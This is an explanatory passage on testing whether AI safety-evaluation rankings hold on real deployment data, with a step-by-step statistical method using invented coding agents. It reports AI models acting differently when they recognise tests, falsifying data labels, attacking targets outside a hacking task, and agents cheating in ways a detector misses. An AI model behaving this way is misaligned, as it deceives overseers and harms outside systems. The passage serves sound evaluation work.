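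Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. They also used a monitor to look for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
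| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 1.5% |

For each traditional test, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, relying largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but doesn't show that it does so unprompted or acts on it. The mathematics exam is as recognisable as the tests for scheming, but led to far less reasoning about oversight. Still, OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

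Testing can reverse the ranking of two models if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of tasks in deployment and model B in 6%, but neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If A recognises 70% of tests and B recognises 20%, their rates in testing are 3% and 4.8%, so A looks better.

Replaying real conversations doesn't always remove the difference between testing and real use. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original runs, which came from several models.

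Astra's expressed awareness probably doesn't explain its lead. To close the gap, Astra would have had to hold back from 39 serious actions in the roughly 5,200 runs where it showed awareness, which is more than ten times the rate in its other runs. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither calculation covers awareness that the model didn't write down. The monitor also relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely to include incriminating information. If the monitor were less than 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the true order would be reversed.

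Two outside groups tested Astra before release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs in one scenario, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither group forecast how often Astra would misbehave in real use, so their results can't be checked against later records the way OpenAI's forecasts can.

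The problem of evaluation awareness seems to be growing. OpenAI's report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### The same graders on both sides

OpenAI's check uses the same graders to produce the forecast and measure the outcome, so any mistake they make consistently appears in both, however good the simulation is. Suppose model A misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies and model B in 30, but the graders catch 90% of A's cases and only 50% of B's. The forecasts would be 18 for A and 15 for B, and the graders would find the same rates after release. The forecasts would match the measured rates exactly, but both would wrongly rank A as misbehaving more often than B.

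A forecast that matches the outcome therefore shows that the measured order carries over to real use, but not that the graders are right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a possible example. In simulation, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other. The company also removes such details from real conversations before grading them, so a check after release could well have produced the same false alarms and seemed to confirm the forecast.

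## How to test whether a ranking survives, step by step

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. A public benchmark used a detector to compare five agents on 1,000 runs each. The detector flagged 3% of Ash's runs as cheating, 5% of Birch's, 8% of Cedar's, 15% of Elm's and 30% of Fir's. (The agents and figures are invented.) Ash looks like the most honest choice. The company can check whether that holds on its own work in nine steps, which mostly take reviewers' time.

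### 1. Name the target data and the claim

"Our coding traffic" is too vague to sample from. A usable definition would be all bug-fixing tasks that staff gave the current agent between September and November. If the company leaves out some tasks, such as those involving customer data, the result won't cover them.

The company also has to state exactly what it is claiming, because the claim determines which comparisons it needs. Showing that Ash cheats least takes four comparisons, one with each rival. A company choosing between two agents it already licenses needs only one, and checking the whole order of all five agents takes ten. Here the claim is that Ash has the lowest true rate of cheating on the target tasks, not that it has the lowest flagged rate.

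The company should also write down what it counts as cheating. If its staff let agents edit outdated tests, counting every edited test as cheating will rank the agents by something the company doesn't care about.

### 2. Decide in advance what counts as survival

Finding no significant change does not show that the ranking held, although people often read it that way. Suppose one agent cheats 3 percentage points more often than another, and they behave differently on 15% of tasks. A test on 100 tasks would miss that gap about 88% of the time.

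A better rule sets a margin, which is the largest difference the company is willing to ignore. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same. Our company might choose half a percentage point and write down three possible outcomes:

- Ash's lead survives if the confidence intervals rule out any rival being more than half a point better.
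- It fails if the interval for at least one rival lies entirely beyond half a point in that rival's favour.
- Anything else is unresolved.

The company should date this rule and save it before anyone sees the target results.

### 3. Collect test sets made in different ways

The company could build three test sets:

- a random sample of logged tasks, rerun with every agent, much as OpenAI replays old conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour
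- tasks that its engineers write, each with a planted chance to cheat
- tasks from a team that has never used an agent

Only the logged tasks represent the target, so the claim depends on them alone. The other two sets help show how far the result extends. If Ash leads on all three, the company has more reason to expect it to lead on next year's work. If it falls behind only where engineers planted an answer key, the company knows which situations to watch.

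The sets should differ in where the tasks came from, who selected them and who wrote them. Three sets that one language model wrote from the same instructions are little better than one large set. A company that trains its own detector should also leave whole sources out of the training data and test the detector on them.

### 4. Run every agent on the same tasks

Each agent should start from an identical copy of the code and run in the program that staff will use, with the same tools and time limit. The copies should have no access to live systems.

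Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. For each task, score the pair 1 if only the first agent cheats, −1 if only the second does and 0 otherwise. If the two differ on a share d of the tasks and the true gap between their rates is δ, this score has a variance of d − δ². The number of tasks needed is then

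n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. If the gap is 3 percentage points and the agents differ on 15% of tasks, n is about 1,300. If the company instead gave each agent separate tasks, and the cheating rates were 10% and 13%, it would need about 1,770 tasks per agent.

Detecting a small gap takes fewer tasks when cheating is rare, because d can't exceed the sum of the two agents' cheating rates. Agents that cheat in 2% and 4% of runs differ on at most 6% of tasks, so about 1,170 tasks are enough to detect the 2-point gap.

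Comparing all ten pairs requires a stricter test for each, which raises the number needed from 1,300 to about 2,200. The number rises further when tasks come from the same project, because they share code and tests and so tend to produce similar results. A thousand tasks from 100 projects are therefore more informative than a thousand from five. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the similarity between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only about a ninth as informative as the same number of unrelated questions.

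Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, asking each of a test's 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking about 610 questions once each would lower it to the same level with less than a third of the runs.

Our company draws 3,000 logged tasks at random, from 150 projects, and runs all five agents on them.

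### 5. Label a random sample from each agent

The labels have to come from a method that doesn't share the detector's mistakes. Human reviewers can read the logs and the changed code without seeing the detector's score or the agent's name. A second language model is a poor substitute because it may overlook the same things as the detector. The company can mix in some runs where it told an agent to cheat and see how many the reviewers catch.

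Purely random labelling takes many labels when cheating is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 labels yield only about 100 true cases. Checking every flagged run and a random sample of the rest takes far fewer. If the detector catches 80 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 99 honest runs, for example, checking every flagged run takes 179 labels.

| | Runs | True cases | Runs labelled | Cases found | Each case counts as |
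|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 179 | 80 | 179 | 80 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 9,821 | 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 9.8 |

Reviewers label about one in 9.8 of the unflagged runs, so each case they find there counts as 9.8 cases. With 80 cases among the flagged runs and 2 in the unflagged sample, the estimate is 80 + 2 × 9.8 = 99.6 cases, or 1.0% of runs. The estimate takes 1,179 labels and has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Labeling the same number of runs chosen at random would give a standard error of 0.29 points, and matching 0.17 that way would take about 3,600 labels.

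Reviewers who read only the flagged runs would find 80 cases and could not know about the other 20, so the detector would seem to catch everything.

If a sample of 1,000 unflagged runs contains no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 29 missed cases among the 9,821.

The detector's scores can also help decide which runs to label. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed cases are among the 821 runs that scored just below the threshold. If a third of the 1,000 labels go to those runs, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 13 to about 9. The lowest-scoring runs still need some labels, because if an agent fools the detector completely, its cheating runs will be among them.

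Mistaken labels matter more among unflagged runs, where one honest run wrongly marked as cheating adds almost ten false cases to the total. A second reviewer should therefore check every unflagged run marked as cheating, which is quick because there are so few.

### 6. Estimate the detector's error rates for each agent

Our company labels every flagged run, plus 1,000 unflagged runs each for Ash, Birch and Cedar. Elm and Fir were so far behind on the benchmark that 300 each are enough. In total, the company labels 4,680 of the 15,000 runs. A company choosing only between Ash and Birch would need fewer than half as many labels.

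The detector flags 66 of Ash's 3,000 runs, and reviewers find cheating in 48 of them. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the unflagged runs and find cheating in 24.

1. There were 2,934 unflagged runs in all, so the 24 cases stand for 24 × 2.934, or about 70.
2. Ash therefore cheated in about 48 + 70 = 118 runs, or 3.9%.
3. The detector caught 48 of those 118, a sensitivity of 41%.
4. It wrongly flagged 18 of about 2,882 honest runs, a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

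As with prediction-powered inference, the labels come from the agent's own runs on the target tasks, so the estimate of 3.9% needs no further correction for the detector's errors. The error rates are still useful because they show why a ranking changed, but they are uncertain. Because only a sample of the unflagged runs was labeled, Ash's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 34% to 50%.

The company should estimate the detector's sensitivity separately for each agent, because a pooled estimate would hide differences between agents that can reverse the ranking.

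### 7. Compare the pairs

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the data. Here it has to resample whole projects, since tasks from the same project aren't independent.

1. Draw 150 projects at random from the 150, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every task from each drawn project, along with all five agents' runs and labels.
3. Recalculate each agent's rate of cheating and the gaps between agents.
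4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for a gap form its 95% confidence interval.

If the data are conversations with several tasks each, the company should resample whole conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly keeps all the rewordings of a question together when resampling. With only a few projects, the bootstrap becomes unreliable, and the company needs to sample more widely.

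Ash has four rivals, so if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one could be as high as 20%. Using 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones caps the total at 5%. For comparing all ten pairs of models, Holm's correction is more efficient. It sorts the p-values, tests the smallest against 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, compares every pair of models and applies this correction.

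Including one agent, such as Ash, twice under different names is also a useful check, at least on a small sample. If the procedure finds a clear difference between the two copies, something is wrong with the sampling or the labels.

### 8. Compare the whole orders

A company that cares about the whole order can turn the pairwise tests into a confidence set for each rank. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, by Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, presents methods for this. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents shown to be better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number shown to be worse. If Cedar is one of five agents, and the tests show that one is better than Cedar and two are worse, Cedar's confidence set is ranks 2 and 3.

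The result depends heavily on what the test treats as independent. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) applied such sets to 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, the sets were wider and overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The wider sets are right for someone whose questions come from a new subject. By the same logic, our company should treat each project as one observation, because next year's tasks will come partly from new projects.

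Neuhof and Benjamini also distinguish confidence sets that are each correct 95% of the time from sets that are all correct at once 95% of the time. Anyone who picks the winner after seeing the results needs the second kind, which is wider.

#### The noise ceiling

Kendall's tau between the benchmark order and the target order is hard to interpret alone, because rankings from two samples of the same distribution won't agree perfectly either. The noise ceiling is the tau we would expect between two such rankings.

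Suppose the true gap between two models equals one standard error of the measured gap. A test then puts them in the right order 84% of the time, and two tests agree on their order 73% of the time. Tau averages the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement over all pairs, and this pair contributes about 0.47. A pair with a gap of two standard errors contributes 0.91. Larger tests have smaller standard errors, which raises the ceiling on tau towards 1.

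The company can draw two bootstrap samples from its target data, rank the models on each, calculate tau between the two rankings, and average tau over many repeats. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses a similar method with two random subsets of equal size. If the benchmark is smaller than the target sample, one of the two draws should match the benchmark's size. The average tau will usually be slightly too high, because chance makes the observed gaps between models larger than the true ones.

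Suppose a researcher compares 16 models, which make 120 pairs, and finds a tau of 0.7 between their rankings on two test sets. That means 18 pairs changed order.

| Noise ceiling | Reversals expected from noise | Reversals observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 18 |

With a ceiling of 0.75, noise could explain nearly all the reversals. A test that noisy could miss real changes, so this result doesn't show that the ranking survived. With a ceiling of 0.95, there are six times as many reversals as noise would produce, so the order has really changed.

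*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement. It tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can search or compare the text. A language model paraphrased, lengthened, shortened or translated the texts in existing test sets.

| Average tau | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Between the original and rewritten texts | 0.56 | 0.76 |
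| Between repeated rewritings | 0.91 | 0.94 |

On the English data, about 22% of pairs changed order after rewriting, compared with 5% between repeated rewritings, so randomness in the rewriting can't explain most of the change. But the repeats all started from the same texts, so the tau of 0.91 between them leaves out the noise from choosing those texts and is probably too high as a ceiling. Translation accounted for much of the change. Tau was 0.37 for translated English texts and 0.74 for changes of wording and style, and the 0.74 is more relevant to a company that works only in English. Frank and Afli say that their rewritings give no general guarantee about real-world shifts.

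When agreement falls far below the ceiling, recomputing the ranking from only some of its tests can show why. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses a program to generate new safety tests for language models. Three separate runs ranked the models almost identically, with an average tau of about 0.93, but the new ranking had a tau of −0.02 with an existing safety leaderboard. The leaderboard averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised tau to 0.67. The leaderboard's scores were bunched near the top, so noise must have lowered the agreement somewhat, but mixing two kinds of test was clearly the larger problem.

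#### What resampling can't show

A ranking that stays the same under resampling may still change on different data. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested resampling on KINA, a benchmark of 899 questions from 261 fields. They repeatedly drew half of the questions at random and ranked the models again. The top ten had an average tau of 0.89 with the full ranking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 94% of draws. These figures somewhat overstate the ranking's stability, because each half is part of the full set it is compared with, and two separate halves would agree less.

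More importantly, every draw has roughly the same mix of subjects as the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini by 62% to 46% on the benchmark's small set of agronomy questions, but an agricultural company could not learn this from the 94%.

#### Agreement by luck

Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the benchmark's order perfectly. It has about a 12% chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.6 and a 20% chance of putting the same model first. A perfect match is therefore good evidence that the benchmark order is better than random, but it doesn't show that the whole order is right, because two models with close scores could be in the wrong order on both tests. With only three models, a perfect match is weaker evidence, because a random order would match one time in six.

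### 9. Repeat the test as the traffic changes

The result covers only the tasks and agent versions tested. The company should rerun the test when a developer updates an agent, staff start using agents for a new kind of work, or someone rewrites the agents' standing instructions.

Between full tests, reviewers can label a small random sample each month. If the company tests each month's sample at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A significant monthly result should therefore lead to a full test, not to an immediate change of agent. Each batch should also include a few old runs, so the company can tell if its reviewers have become stricter.

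### Reading the results

Here are the company's results, all invented, from the 3,000 tasks. The possible ranks come from comparing all ten pairs with Holm's correction.

| Agent | Flagged, benchmark | Flagged, target | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True rate of cheating (95% interval) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3% | 2.2% | 41% | 0.6% | 3.9% (2.8–5.1%) | 2–3 |
| Birch | 5% | 2.5% | 94% | 1.1% | 1.5% (1.0–2.2%) | 1 |
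| Cedar | 8% | 4.3% | 86% | 1.3% | 3.5% (2.6–4.3%) | 2–3 |
| Elm | 15% | 9.0% | 86% | 2.0% | 8.4% (6.7–10.1%) | 4 |
| Fir | 30% | 18.0% | 91% | 2.4% | 17.6% (15.5–19.7%) | 5 |

Ash's lead over Birch did not hold. Birch cheats 2.4 points less often than Ash, and the interval for that gap, corrected for four comparisons, runs from 0.8 to 4.1 points, which is entirely above the half-point margin.

The detector ranks the agents in the same order on the benchmark and on the company's tasks, so tau between its two rankings is 1. Someone who compared only the flagged rates would have wrongly concluded that the ranking had survived. Ash came first because the detector misses more than half of its cheating.

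Ash may not have been the most honest agent even on the benchmark. If the detector's error rates were the same there, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives true benchmark rates of about 6.0% for Ash and 4.2% for Birch. The company would have to label some benchmark runs to confirm this, but it can choose an agent without doing so.

Birch's low rate depends partly on luck, because reviewers found only one case among the 1,000 unflagged runs they read. The true share of missed cases could plausibly be as high as 0.56%. That would raise Birch's rate to about 2.0%, still about half of Ash's.

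Tau between the benchmark order and the estimated true order is 0.6, compared with a ceiling of about 0.92 for two target samples of this size. Ash changed places with both Birch and Cedar, but only the change with Birch is established. The corrected interval for the gap between Ash and Cedar runs from 1.4 points in Ash's favour to 2.3 points in Cedar's. More labels could settle that order, but the company has no reason to pay for them if it can use Birch.
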